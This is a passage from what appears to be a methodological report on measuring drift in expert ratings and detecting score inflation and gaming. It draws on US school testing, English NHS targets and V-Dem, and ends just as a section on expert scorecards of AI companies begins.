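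Eight marks per reviewer can be too few to correct for severity. Suppose reviewers' severities differ with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and a single mark strays from the reviewer's usual standard with a standard deviation of 0.9. After eight companies, the error in a reviewer's estimated severity is at least 0.9 / √8, or 0.32. That is larger than the typical severity, so subtracting the estimate would on average make the scores worse. Subtracting it helps only when a reviewer has marked more than nine companies. *Adjustment for Reader Rating Behavior in the Test of Written English* (1996), a report on an English test for non-native speakers, found a similar pattern in real data. Correcting for readers' severity reduced the error in all essay scores except those given by readers with small workloads.

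Drift is harder to measure than severity because both rounds contribute error. If a reviewer marks n old cases in each round, the standard error of the change is 0.9 × √(2/n), which is 0.45 for eight cases. The reviewer would have to mark 72 cases in each round for a drift of 0.3 points to be twice its standard error. The panel could measure its average drift with the same precision if its six members each marked 12 cases per round, provided that their errors were independent.

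Scoring each company on several criteria gives more marks, but because of the rater effect described earlier, six marks for one company provide less information than one mark for each of six companies.

Borrowing information from other reviewers, as Bayesian models can, does not help much either. Mignemi and colleagues write that it is difficult to learn how raters in general vary when a panel has, for example, five raters and 30 subjects, and they recommend treating each rater's parameters separately. The size of a reviewer's typical step, σ, is even harder to estimate, because a reviewer who has served in all three yearly rounds has made only two steps, and one who missed the first has made only one.

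Turnover also shifts the panel's average score. With the same spread of severities, replacing two of the six reviewers at random typically moves the average by 0.1 points, and replacing all six moves it by about 0.17. If the companies' real progress in a year would raise their scores by 0.1 points, ordinary turnover can hide that gain or make it look twice as large.

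## How the rated learn to score well

Correcting for the reviewers addresses only one side of a rating, because the people and institutions they rate also learn from each round. In an invented example, a ministry rates hospitals every year on the share of patients they treat within 12 weeks. After the first round, managers at one hospital see that aftercare earns no points, so they move nurses from aftercare to surgery. The next year they notice that patients with complications take up the most time in theatre, and start referring them elsewhere. By the third round they have realised that a wait of 11 weeks counts the same as a wait of two, so they treat whoever is closest to the limit first, and waits bunch just under 12 weeks. Then a clerk finds that waits are counted from the day the hospital logs the referral letter, so staff start leaving letters unlogged for a week, and eventually somebody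 alters the dates.

All of these steps raise the score, but they are not equally dishonest. Moving the nurses breaks no rule, and may be what the ministry wanted if long waits were doing more harm than poor aftercare. The rating may also have led the hospital to hire another surgeon, an honest improvement. The published score does not show whether a gain came from the new surgeon or from the letters in the tray. Surveying patients about how long they had waited could show this, as long as nobody had a reason to manipulate the answers.

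*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites anecdotal evidence that surgeons become reluctant to operate on high-risk patients when death rates are public. If a surgeon normally loses two patients in 100, one more death raises the rate by half, so avoiding a single risky case can noticeably affect the rate.

Gaming can also hold scores down. If next year's target depends on this year's result, a manager who does too well will face a harder target. Bevan and Hood quote Alec Nove's remark about Soviet industry that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". A rating of factories run this way would have understated what they could do.

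### Koretz's account of score inflation

Much of the evidence comes from American schools, where states test nearly all pupils in certain grades every year. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz argues that scores can become inflated without anybody cheating. Suppose a mathematics curriculum has ten equally important topics, pupils have mastered 60% of each, and the state test always covers the same four. Once teachers have seen a few years' tests, they spend more time on those four topics, where mastery rises to 80%, and less on the other six, where it falls to 50%. The test score rises by 20 points, but mastery of the whole curriculum rises by only 2, to 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62%. If mastery of the six neglected topics had fallen to 45%, overall mastery would have dropped to 59% and the test score would still have risen by 20 points.

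Aligning the test with the curriculum does not always prevent score inflation, although many educators believed it would. In the example, all four tested topics are in the curriculum, so the test is aligned, but the scores are still inflated. Koretz, writing in Education Week (2008), says inflation occurs whenever teachers neglect other material that matters for the conclusions people draw from the scores. He cites Kentucky's state test, which was based on the state's standards and produced some of the most serious inflation researchers have recorded.

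His other condition is that the test must be predictable in its content, format, style or scoring, since teachers cannot prepare pupils for a test they know nothing about. Another piece in Education Week (2008) describes administrators and teachers who work out which concepts appear on the test every year and change their lessons to match. Pupils then do poorly on a slightly different test of the same subject. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, recommends redesigning tests, setting targets that schools can attain, using several measures and giving professional judgement a role again.

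### State tests compared with the national assessment

If scores on a state test are inflated, they should rise faster than the same state's scores on NAEP, the national assessment described earlier. Schools have little reason to prepare for NAEP because it has no direct consequences for them. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) made this comparison and found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

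Jacob also looked at individual questions from Texas to see why scores on the state test had risen faster than scores on NAEP in the 1990s. The two tests covered somewhat different skills and used different formats, and among fourth graders these differences could explain the larger gains on the state test. These pupils may have made real progress on what the state tested, but little of it carried over to what NAEP tested. Among eighth graders the differences could not explain the trends, so something else must have contributed.

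*Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) is the most detailed comparison so far. It compares two-year changes in reading and mathematics between 2009 and 2024, for fourth and eighth graders in all 50 states and Washington, DC. It leaves out 2019 to 2022, which spanned three years and the pandemic, and every case in which a state had changed its test or pass marks. That leaves 628 pairs of changes, 327 of them since 2015.

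To check that they had found all the changed tests, the researchers rechecked the documentation for cases where the two trends differed widely. They mixed in some cases with small differences and searched without knowing which were which, because knowing might have made them look harder for an excuse to discard the cases with large differences.

Their model starts from the fact that neither test measures a state's progress exactly:

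observed change = true change + error

NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state, grade and subject, so a state's average can rise just because the sample includes stronger pupils. State tests cover nearly everyone, so their sampling error is very small. Because the researchers know roughly how large the sampling errors are, they can subtract their effect from the observed variation between states. They can then estimate how much the true changes vary, how closely the true changes on the two tests are related, and how far apart they are on average.

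State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by 0.045 standard deviations per two years over the whole period, and by 0.049 in the years since 2015. A gain of 0.05 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. That is small, but in the later years the two trends went in opposite directions, with state scores rising by an average of 0.041 and NAEP scores falling by 0.008. If the difference continued for ten years, it would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move the same pupil to the 60th percentile. Earlier studies, including Jacob's, had found a difference of about 0.08 per two years in the states they covered.

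The difference may not all be inflation. Teachers may have successfully taught material that their state values but NAEP does not test. Reardon and colleagues report the 0.05 without attributing it to a particular cause.

The reliability of the NAEP trends, meaning the share of the observed variation between states that reflects true differences, was 0.49 over the whole period and 0.38 since 2015. About 62% of the variation in the later years was therefore noise. A commentator who praises one state for a two-year gain on NAEP and criticises another for a loss may well be responding to differences in which pupils were sampled.

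The correlation between the true changes on the two tests was 0.47 for the whole period and 0.61 since 2015. These figures may be too low, because the researchers assumed that state tests have almost no error beyond what comes from sampling and from estimating averages from published results. States change some of the questions each year and use the repeated ones to keep the scale constant, so the choice of which questions to repeat adds some error. When the researchers allowed for a plausible amount of this error, the correlation since 2015 rose to as much as 0.87. The average difference between the tests hardly changed.

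### How a biased test can improve an estimate

A state test that exaggerates progress can still help to estimate how a state's pupils would have done on NAEP. If every state test exaggerated by exactly 0.05, an analyst could subtract 0.05 and have a nearly perfect measure. In reality the exaggeration varies, so the analyst also has to discount any unusually large or small change. Using the estimates since 2015, the calculation is approximately

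estimated NAEP change = −0.008 + 0.22 × (state-test change − 0.041)

The model calculates the factor of 0.22 from how closely changes on the two tests are related and how much the state results vary. If a state's own test rises by 0.14, the estimated NAEP change is about 0.014. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the average.

| Estimate of a state's true NAEP change | Typical error, in standard deviations |
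|---|---|
| State-test change as published | 0.087 |
| State-test change minus the average difference | 0.072 |
| Observed NAEP change | 0.046 |
| Average NAEP change, used for every state | 0.032 |
| State-test change after shrinkage | 0.025 |
| Both tests combined, after shrinkage | 0.022 |

The fourth row is not one of the researchers' five estimates, but it follows from the variation they report. Assigning every state the average change would be more accurate than using each state's own NAEP result. Much of the advantage of shrinkage over NAEP therefore comes from pulling unusual results toward the average, and the state tests account for the smaller improvement from 0.032 to 0.025. They contributed even less over the whole period since 2009, when the correlation was lower.

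Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate overall but is unfair to exceptional states, because a state whose pupils truly made rapid progress will get an estimate too close to the average. The method also depends on knowing how much the state tests exaggerate, which only NAEP can show. The exaggeration was about zero from 2011 to 2013 and 0.085 from 2013 to 2015, although the second figure rests on only 26 cases. In a year without NAEP, an analyst has to assume that state tests exaggerate about as much as they did in other years. When Reardon and colleagues tested this by predicting periods they had left out of the model, the typical gap between the predicted and observed NAEP changes ranged from 0.039 to 0.064. Some of that gap is NAEP's own error.

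### High stakes or lax security

The controversy over score inflation began with John Cannell, a West Virginia physician, who reported in 1987 that pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial elementary-school tests. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. It was possible without cheating because publishers calculated the "national average" from an earlier sample of pupils, and later pupils could exceed it. But Cannell mainly suspected cheating and lax security.

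Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, argues that Koretz and his colleagues wrongly used Cannell's findings as evidence against high-stakes testing. Only one of the tests had direct consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. School districts bought the others, gave them without outside supervision, could reuse the same questions for years and sometimes marked the answers themselves. Administrators then announced the results in press releases. Phelps concludes that lax security inflates scores, whatever the stakes.

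His data are too weak to establish this. He measures inflation as the number of percentile points by which a state exceeded the national average, adjusted for how well it did on NAEP. Inflation was 11.4 points in 13 states with a high-stakes test and 8.2 in 12 states without one. The difference is not statistically significant, but it favours the theory he rejects. It is also larger than the difference between 12 states with lax security (10.6) and six with tight security (8.9). Eight of the ten states with tight security had high-stakes tests, compared with four of the 19 with lax security. If stakes increase inflation and security reduces it, each would partly hide the other's effect.

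Phelps also cites research that found coaching for the SAT, the American college admission test, raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics, which he calls virtually nothing. But these gains are two to three times the two-year difference between state tests and NAEP, so coaching effects of that size would matter a good deal for trends. An SAT course is also much shorter than a school year, in which teachers can drop whole topics.

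Phelps has a stronger case when he says that Cannell's tests had low stakes in the modern sense. This suggests that the prospect of good or bad publicity can be enough to inflate scores, which is relevant to any rating whose only sanction is embarrassment. His point about security also fits Koretz's account, since reused questions are about as predictable as a test can be. Lax security gives schools an opportunity to act on the motive that high stakes create. Both sides agree that inflation exists. *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a hostile review in Nonpartisan Education Review, the site that published Phelps, accepts that it is real and common.

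### Targets in the English health service

From 2001, the British government gave English hospitals, and later ambulance services and other health organisations, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The rating depended heavily on a few key targets, especially those for waiting times. Newspapers published the results, and managers of organisations with no stars could lose their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings, which makes them a useful comparison.

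Reported waiting times in England fell sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. According to official figures, virtually no patients in England had been waiting over a year for a planned hospital admission in March 2003, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Patient surveys cited by Bevan and Hood suggest that part of the improvement was real. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. But the official figure for 2004/05 was 96%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but to produce a gap of 19 points they would have to overestimate much more often than they underestimated.

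Hospitals found several ways to meet waiting-time targets. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of their entering the building. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, because a target limited how long patients could wait for a bed. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff while the government was measuring performance. Patients who came during that period did wait less, but their waits were a poor guide to the rest of the year.

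The worst harm that Bevan and Hood report came from a hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

Ambulance services allow a better estimate of how much of a gain was false. Their main target was to reach 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that 3 of 32 English services met it in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 in 2004–05. Wales and Scotland stayed below 60%. For less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, only one English service reached 75% in any year, and the lowest figure in England fell from 35% to 27%.

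Inspectors then looked at how many calls each service had recorded at each response time. Without manipulation, the number should decline fairly smoothly as times get longer. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and too few calls just after it, suggesting that staff had changed times that were slightly over the limit. The inspectors used the pattern between seven and eight minutes to predict the number of calls between eight and nine, then compared this with the number recorded. They found such "corrections" in about a third of services.

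They estimated that the most drastic corrections had improved a service's result by at most 6%, while results had improved by up to 20%. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the targets produced substantial real gains. But the estimate covers only one form of gaming. Services also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classified this way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. A service that reserved the category for calls it could reach quickly would have raised its score without leaving a spike. Staff at many services alleged this, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

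The practice continued in Wiltshire up to three years after inspectors had identified the service there as one of the worst offenders. Between April 2005 and July 2006, control-room staff altered the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls.

Together, the surveys and the comparison with the rest of the UK make it very likely that English patients waited less, though the improvement was smaller than the official figures showed. It is much less certain that the health service as a whole improved. Bevan and Hood point out that an organisation that reports meeting its targets may have done well in everything, neglected whatever had no target, met the targets in a way that defeats their purpose, or missed them and falsified the data. Nobody audited the data systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how common each of these was. They also feared that honest managers would start gaming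 after seeing that honesty had put them at a disadvantage.

### The performance paradox

The ambulance results also became more alike. In 2000–01, the share of urgent calls that English services reached in time ranged from 42% to 87%, and by 2004–05 it ranged from 68% to 88%. In 1994 the organisation researchers Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued that results generally converge as people learn what a performance measure rewards, so the measure loses its ability to distinguish good performers from bad ones. Organisations may speed up this convergence by replacing whoever scores worst.

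This can happen well below the top of a scale, so it is broader than the saturation described earlier. Suppose companies' true scores on some criterion have a standard deviation of 10 points and measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. True differences then account for 10² / (10² + 5²), or 80%, of the variation in measured scores. If the companies learn until their true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the share falls to 3² / (3² + 5²), or 26%. The ranking then mostly reflects measurement error, even though the measurement is as accurate as before.

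When scores converge because the weakest performers have caught up, that is good, even though the measure has become less useful. If gaming made them converge, the differences in quality remain but the measure no longer detects them. A study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the clinical quality of their adult intensive care. The ratings depended mostly on other things, so this does not prove that gaming had removed an earlier relationship, but patients could not use the stars to find good intensive care.

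Organisations usually respond by adding new measures. A new measure has to pick up differences that the old one misses to distinguish between performers who now score alike, so the two tend to be only weakly correlated. Organisations therefore accumulate measures that rank performers differently. Meyer and Gupta saw an advantage in this, arguing that organisations keep control partly by never settling what performance is. The measures that still separate good performers from bad are often the newest, so they offer the least history to anyone following scores over time.

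For a similar reason, Bevan and Hood recommend publishing the general standards but making the timing and details of monitoring partly random, as with speed cameras whose locations drivers know without knowing which ones are switched on. This would make gaming harder, but it would also give a hospital that honestly wanted to improve less guidance on what to work on.

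## How to separate drift from improvement

The most direct check for drift is to have current reviewers score anchor cases from an earlier round. This check misses some things, so organisers may also need designs that deal with new criteria, new reviewers or gaming.

### Re-marking old files

When large testing programmes reuse an essay question, they have the new raters also score a sample of the answers from the first occasion, a practice they call trend scoring. Repeating the question is not enough, because different people mark the answers each time. Yen, Ochieng and colleagues warn in *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* that differences between one year's raters and the next can make such questions unsuitable for linking two rounds. In *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, Liao et al. found large errors when they linked two versions of a test through questions that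 included human-marked ones without re-marking the old answers.

The organisers of an expert panel keep each round's evidence exactly as the reviewers saw it. In the next round, they remove dates and other clues from some of the old files and mix these files with the new ones, so that reviewers don't know whether a file is old or new.

Suppose a panel's average score has risen by 0.6 points since the last round. The panel re-marks ten old files, and the new marks average 0.4 higher than the old ones. The estimated drift is therefore 0.4 points, which leaves an estimated improvement of 0.2.

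Ten files are a small sample, and the change will differ from file to file. If the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of their average is 0.5 / √10, or about 0.16. A 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side, rather than the usual 1.96, because the standard deviation is itself estimated from only ten files. The interval is therefore about 0.04 to 0.76 for drift and −0.16 to 0.56 for improvement. The panel has fairly good evidence that its marking has become more lenient, but it can't rule out that the companies haven't improved at all.

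More files would narrow the interval. This table assumes that the average difference and the standard deviation stay the same.

| Old files re-marked | 95% interval for drift | Improvement left from a rise of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.22 to 1.02 | −0.42 to 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.04 to 0.76 | −0.16 to 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.17 to 0.63 | −0.03 to 0.43 |
| 40 | 0.24 to 0.56 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

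The panel would need at least 27 files to rule out zero improvement, and many panels have never rated that many.

These intervals cover only the error from re-marking these files rather than others, including chance errors in each file's marks. The standard error depends only on how much the differences vary, so it doesn't reflect a bias shared by every file. If the reviewers recognised all ten old files and gave each an extra 0.2 points, every difference would rise by 0.2 and the standard deviation would still be 0.5. The interval would shift by 0.2 without getting wider. The interval for improvement also leaves out the marking errors in the published rise of 0.6, and it is valid only if reviewers are as lenient towards new files as towards old ones.

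Subtracting the drift makes the two panels' scores comparable, but it does not mean that the earlier panel was right. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, testing programmes use the difference between the panels' averages to make this adjustment, and it usually doesn't matter to them which panel marked better.

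### Which old files to choose

The choice of files to re-mark can by itself create or hide apparent drift. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) illustrates this with an extreme case in which marking is so unreliable that an essay is equally likely to get a 1 or a 2 the second time, whatever it got the first time. The new marks average 1.5 whichever essays are chosen. If the organisers choose 100 essays of which 90 originally got a 2, the old average is 1.9 and the raters seem to have become stricter by 0.4. If 80 of the 100 originally got a 1, the old average is 1.2 and the raters seem to have become more lenient by 0.3, although they mark the same way in both cases.

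Expert marks are more reliable than that, but a weaker form of the problem remains. Some files with very high marks got them partly by luck, and those files will probably get lower marks the second time. A panel that re-marks only its best files will therefore tend to conclude that it has become stricter.

Testing programmes sometimes choose equal numbers of papers from each score level to get enough papers with rare scores. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, which used between 50 and 1,000 papers, a standard significance test falsely detected drift far too often with this kind of sample. The test worked properly when the sample had the same mix of old scores as the original round.

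If two raters marked the papers the first time, an analyst can separate drift from luck in the first mark. For papers that the first rater gave a 4, for example, the analyst compares the second rater's original marks with the new marks. Luck in the first mark affects both sets equally, so a difference between them points to drift. In the simulations, this worked well however the organisers had chosen the papers. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) showed that the choice of papers can also distort how often old and new marks agree, so counting agreements does not solve the problem. A small panel can avoid the problem by re-marking every file from the last round.

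### Bridge studies for new criteria

If the criteria have also changed, re-marking old files under the new criteria mixes the effect of that change with any drift in the reviewers. A bridge study separates the two by applying the old and new criteria to the same files in one round. Suppose a set of old files averaged 6.0 when the earlier panel scored them. The current panel gives them 6.4 under the old criteria and 5.9 under the new. The reviewers have become 0.4 more lenient, and the new criteria lower scores by 0.5. If the panel had used only the new criteria, it would have seen a fall of 0.1 and might have concluded that little had changed.

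Scoring files under both the old and new criteria can double the marking, although reviewers need to give two scores only on the criteria that changed. It is also hard for one reviewer to apply both versions independently. A reviewer who has just failed a company under a strict criterion may be reluctant to pass it under a looser one. NAEP avoided this in 1988 by giving its two tests to different random samples of pupils. A panel can do something similar by splitting its reviewers into two halves and its files into two sets. One half applies the old criteria to the first set and the new criteria to the second, and the other half does the opposite. Nobody scores a file twice, and any difference in severity between the two halves cancels out.

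Sometimes the panel can compare two years only by applying the old criteria to the new files. If the new criteria cover protection for whistleblowers and nobody requested that evidence last year, last year's files will score badly on it whatever the companies were doing.

When only the formula changes, old and new ratings can be compared without collecting new judgements. The team behind the Worldwide Governance Indicators rebuilt its statistical model in 2025 and recalculated its estimates back to 1996, according to *Replicating and extending the UD scores*, the documentation for a software package. The package also preserves the earlier series, so users can compare the two to see how much the revision changed a particular country's estimates.

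### Overlapping panels

Organisers can also have reviewers rate some of the same cases, so that the many-facet Rasch model or a similar method can separate strict reviewers from lenient ones. These methods don't detect a change that all the reviewers share.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, relies heavily on overlapping ratings. Its experts rate matters such as electoral violence and media bias in 182 countries, with about five experts for each country and topic. Most experts know one country well, so they can't all score the same cases, but about 600 of them also rate at least one other country. Historians who rate the years before 1900 usually continue to 1920, so both they and the modern experts rate 20 of the same years. New recruits score a few past years, such as 1900, 1925 and 1950, and V-Dem uses these ratings only to learn how each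 recruit uses the scale.

A panel could easily copy V-Dem's arrangement for recruits by asking a new member to score a few files that the others have already scored. But according to V-Dem's methodology document of March 2026, the overlaps between countries are still too sparse to make the ratings fully comparable, so the project also relies on other statistical techniques and on invented cases. A panel whose members all rate the same eight companies has a denser overlap within each round, but it needs overlap between rounds, which few panels plan for.

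### Audit measures and built-in audit questions

Even a panel that re-marks old files perfectly can mistake gaming for improvement. To detect gaming, organisers can compare the scores with an audit measure, a second measure of the same construct with lower stakes. NAEP served this purpose for the American state tests.

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes several weaknesses of separate audit tests. Often no suitable test exists, or schools give it only every few years. Audit tests rarely use the same scale as the main test, and pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. The paper proposes putting audit questions into the main test instead.

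Some audit questions would cover important material that the test normally leaves out, and others would cover the usual material in an unfamiliar style. For example, a test-preparation book for Massachusetts pupils pointed out that questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally had whole-number answers, and advised memorising the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. An audit question could use a triangle to which those ratios don't apply, so that pupils would need to know the theorem itself to solve it.

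Suppose pupils answer 60% of the ordinary questions and 50% of the audit questions correctly in the first year. Three years later the figures are 75% and 54%. The gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 21, so 11 of the 15 points gained on the ordinary questions may be inflation.

The designers have to decide when to introduce the audit questions. If they include them from the start, they have a baseline from before anybody could prepare, but they don't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit. Teachers may also learn the audit questions, though designers can reduce this risk by rotating several sets. If the designers wait a few years, they can study the old tests and preparation books and target the patterns that teachers actually use. Without a baseline, they can't measure the inflation that has already happened, but they can check whether the audit questions are unusually hard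 for pupils at schools with fast-rising scores. In an earlier study of Kentucky's test, Koretz and Barron made a similar comparison using new and reused questions. They found a modest relationship of this kind in three of four comparisons in mathematics and none in reading.

Koretz and Béguin describe two more options. Designers can include some audit questions from the start and add others later, if the test has room. Or they can create a late baseline by giving both kinds of question to pupils elsewhere who have had no reason to prepare for the test. The late baseline needs cooperation from schools that gain nothing from it, and those pupils may skip the harder questions.

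Audit questions also reveal a weakness in the repeated questions that testing programmes use to keep a scale constant. If teachers have coached pupils on those questions, the pupils do better on them without knowing more of the subject. The programme records this as real progress, and the inflation becomes part of the scale. The same could happen to an expert panel that repeated a few questions every year as fixed points, because companies would learn to answer them.

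An audit measure is useful only if the organisers specify what they want to know. Koretz and Béguin criticise a panel that considered how to use NAEP to check state tests. The panel decided that any gain on NAEP should be enough to confirm a gain on a state test, partly because the tests had different formats. But if the public wants to know whether pupils can do mathematics, progress that disappears in another format is a reason for concern.

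A disagreement between the main measure and the audit does not show which of them is wrong. Expert ratings suggest that democracy has declined around the world, but Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, find that objective indicators, such as how well incumbents do in elections, show little evidence of a decline over the past decade. The experts may have started to rate more harshly, or leaders may be undermining democracy in subtler ways that objective indicators miss. Little and Meng's reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, says the dispute is mainly about which of these explains the difference.

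Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether general pessimism about democracy makes experts rate particular countries more harshly. They asked 334 V-Dem experts about trends in the world and in their own country, and randomly chose half of them to answer the question about the world first. On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1, that half rated their own country's trend 0.04 lower on average than the other half did, with a 95% interval from 0.11 lower to 0.02 higher. The researchers, whose paper V-Dem published, conclude that general pessimism is unlikely to explain the decline in the ratings.

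The experiment is a good test of whether a reminder changes an answer, but 88% of the experts already thought that global democracy had declined, so the reminder may have added little. Oddly, it did make them significantly less positive about trends in restaurant quality in their country. The experiment can't show whether experts now expect more of a "free and fair" election than they did ten years ago. Re-marking old files could show this, but democracy experts mostly work from their own knowledge, so there are no old files to re-mark.

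### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented case, which reviewers score alongside the real ones. It might describe a laboratory that lets an outside organisation test each new model for two weeks before release and publishes a summary of the results. If reviewers gave the vignette 6 in one round and give the same vignette 5 in the next, they have probably become stricter.

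The method comes from surveys in which people rate their own health or circumstances. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, describes a test of it with an eye chart. Slovak respondents did better on the chart than Chinese respondents but rated their own eyesight worse. After the researchers used vignettes to correct for differences in how people used the scale, the ratings gave the same order as the chart.

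The method needs two assumptions. Reviewers must apply the same standard to the vignettes as to real cases, and they must all picture the same level of quality when they read a vignette. *Slipping anchor?* proposes statistical tests of both. In repeated ratings, both assumptions must also hold from one round to the next. The first would fail if reviewers became 0.4 points more lenient towards real companies but only 0.1 towards invented ones. Subtracting the change in the vignette scores would then remove only a quarter of the drift. This could easily happen if reviewers became more lenient because they worried about complaints, since an invented company can't complain. The second assumption would fail if the vignette said that a laboratory tests "its most capable models" and reviewers imagined much more powerful systems each year.

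Vignettes take little effort to score because they are short and reviewers don't need to know about a particular case. V-Dem began in 2015/2016 with 116 vignettes for 31 of its questions, and later added them for essentially all the questions its experts answer. Writing good vignettes takes more effort. The guide recommends concrete descriptions that are evenly spaced across the range of real cases, since a vignette that everybody scores 10 provides no information. It also recommends presenting them in random order and after the real question, so that they don't influence the answer. Surveys covering much of the world have usually used five to seven vignettes per question, and the guide suggests that less varied groups may need far fewer.

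### Tests of measurement invariance

The ordinary scores contain some evidence of drift even if nobody re-marks anything. Tests of measurement invariance ask whether the criteria relate to the construct in the same way in both rounds. They usually assume that

score on a criterion = a + b × quality + error

Each criterion has its own slope, b, which is how strongly the score responds to a company's underlying quality, and its own intercept, a, which is the score expected at a fixed reference level of quality. Analysts first check whether the same criteria belong together in both rounds, then whether each criterion's slope is the same in both rounds, and then whether its intercept is. They need both to be equal to compare average quality between the two rounds.

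Suppose scores for policy, testing and governance all rise by about half a point, as they would if companies had become somewhat better overall, but scores for incident reporting rise by 1.5. If the slopes are similar, the test will show a higher intercept for incident reporting. The criterion may have become easier, companies may be gaming it, or they may have made a special effort to report incidents. The organisers can't determine which from the test alone, but they can see which criterion to investigate. A slope that falls towards zero indicates a different problem, which is that the criterion no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones.

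If reviewers become half a point more lenient on every criterion and the slopes are equal, these tests cannot distinguish the change from a real improvement at every company. The analyst has to assume that at least one criterion has stayed fixed, and only outside evidence, such as re-marked files, can support that assumption. Koretz and Béguin use audit questions as the fixed point when they compare a model in which the repeated questions are equally difficult in both years with one in which their difficulty can change.

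The tests require no extra marking, but they usually need hundreds of cases. With four criteria, the model has an intercept, a slope and an error variance for each, or 12 numbers to estimate in each round, and eight companies are far too few for that.

### How the links fail

Reviewers often recognise old files, even undated ones, from details such as a discussion of a model from three years ago. Removing every such clue takes a long time and may remove evidence the reviewers need. A reviewer who recognises a file may also remember its published score and stay close to it, which makes the panel look more stable than it is.

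Hindsight can change how reviewers judge an old file. If a company later broke a promise in its safety policy, reviewers may find the promise less convincing than the earlier panel did. They would then mark old files more strictly than new ones, and the organisers would underestimate any leniency. Re-marking can also miss leniency caused by fear of giving low scores, because a low mark on a three-year-old file harms nobody. This is another reason to hide which files are old.

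If companies find out which old file the panel uses as its anchor case for good practice, they can copy its format. Anchor cases also become outdated. A test that looked thorough when systems could only answer questions may look inadequate once they can act on their own. Reviewers who mark it lower are applying a stricter standard, perhaps rightly, and re-marking will show the change. But if the file doesn't say what the system could do, reviewers may imagine a more capable one and judge the test against that instead of the system that was actually tested.

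No link can make old and new scores comparable once the organisers have redefined the construct, as in gamma change. Suppose "safety" used to mean that a chatbot avoided offensive answers, and now means that people can keep control of the system. If the old files contain enough evidence about control, the panel can re-mark them under the new definition and start a new series from those scores. Otherwise, the new series has to start in the current year.

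### What a small panel can afford

Suppose eight reviewers rate eight companies, and each also re-marks three of last year's eight files, assigned so that every file gets three new marks. This adds 24 marks to the 64 for the new files, or about 38% more work. If a single mark varies around the reviewer's usual standard with a standard deviation of 0.9, as in an earlier example, and the errors are independent, the panel can estimate its average drift on these files to within about ±0.42 points. If every reviewer re-marked all eight files, the work would double and the margin would shrink only to ±0.31.

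The version with less re-marking would detect a drift of half a point, but not one of 0.2. It's better to publish the estimated drift next to the scores than to subtract it automatically, since the correction could easily be larger than the true drift. In Liao et al.'s study, one re-marker gave results similar to those from two, so each old file may not need several marks. All of a panel's members still need to take part, because the aim is to measure how the whole panel has changed.

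The panel should also re-mark some files from its first round every few years, because errors build up when each year is compared only with the one before. When criteria change, the panel can score that year's new files under both the old and new versions of those criteria. Two or three vignettes would add a few minutes for each reviewer. To check for gaming, the panel can ask the companies one unannounced question.

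Language models could make re-marking much cheaper. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had two models answer 53 of V-Dem's questions for 171 countries, for less than €150. On average, GPT-4o scored countries 0.28 points lower than the experts did, and Llama-3.1 scored them 0.5 points higher. Weidmann and colleagues conclude that it's hard to replace experts with such models because nobody knows the direction and size of a model's bias in advance. A constant bias wouldn't prevent a panel from measuring drift, because it would cancel out if the same version of a model scored the files from both rounds. But the models differed more from the experts on countries that the experts disagreed about, so the bias may change if the new files are harder to judge. The study used models from 2024 that rated countries from memory, and newer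 ones reading a company's documents may behave differently. A panel could use a model as an extra check if it can still run the same version next year.

If the panel has no time for any of this, it should at least save the evidence, the criteria and each reviewer's marks so that a later panel can do the re-marking. Without a saved copy, re-marking may be impossible if the only evidence was a web page that the company has since rewritten.

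## Expert scorecards of AI companies

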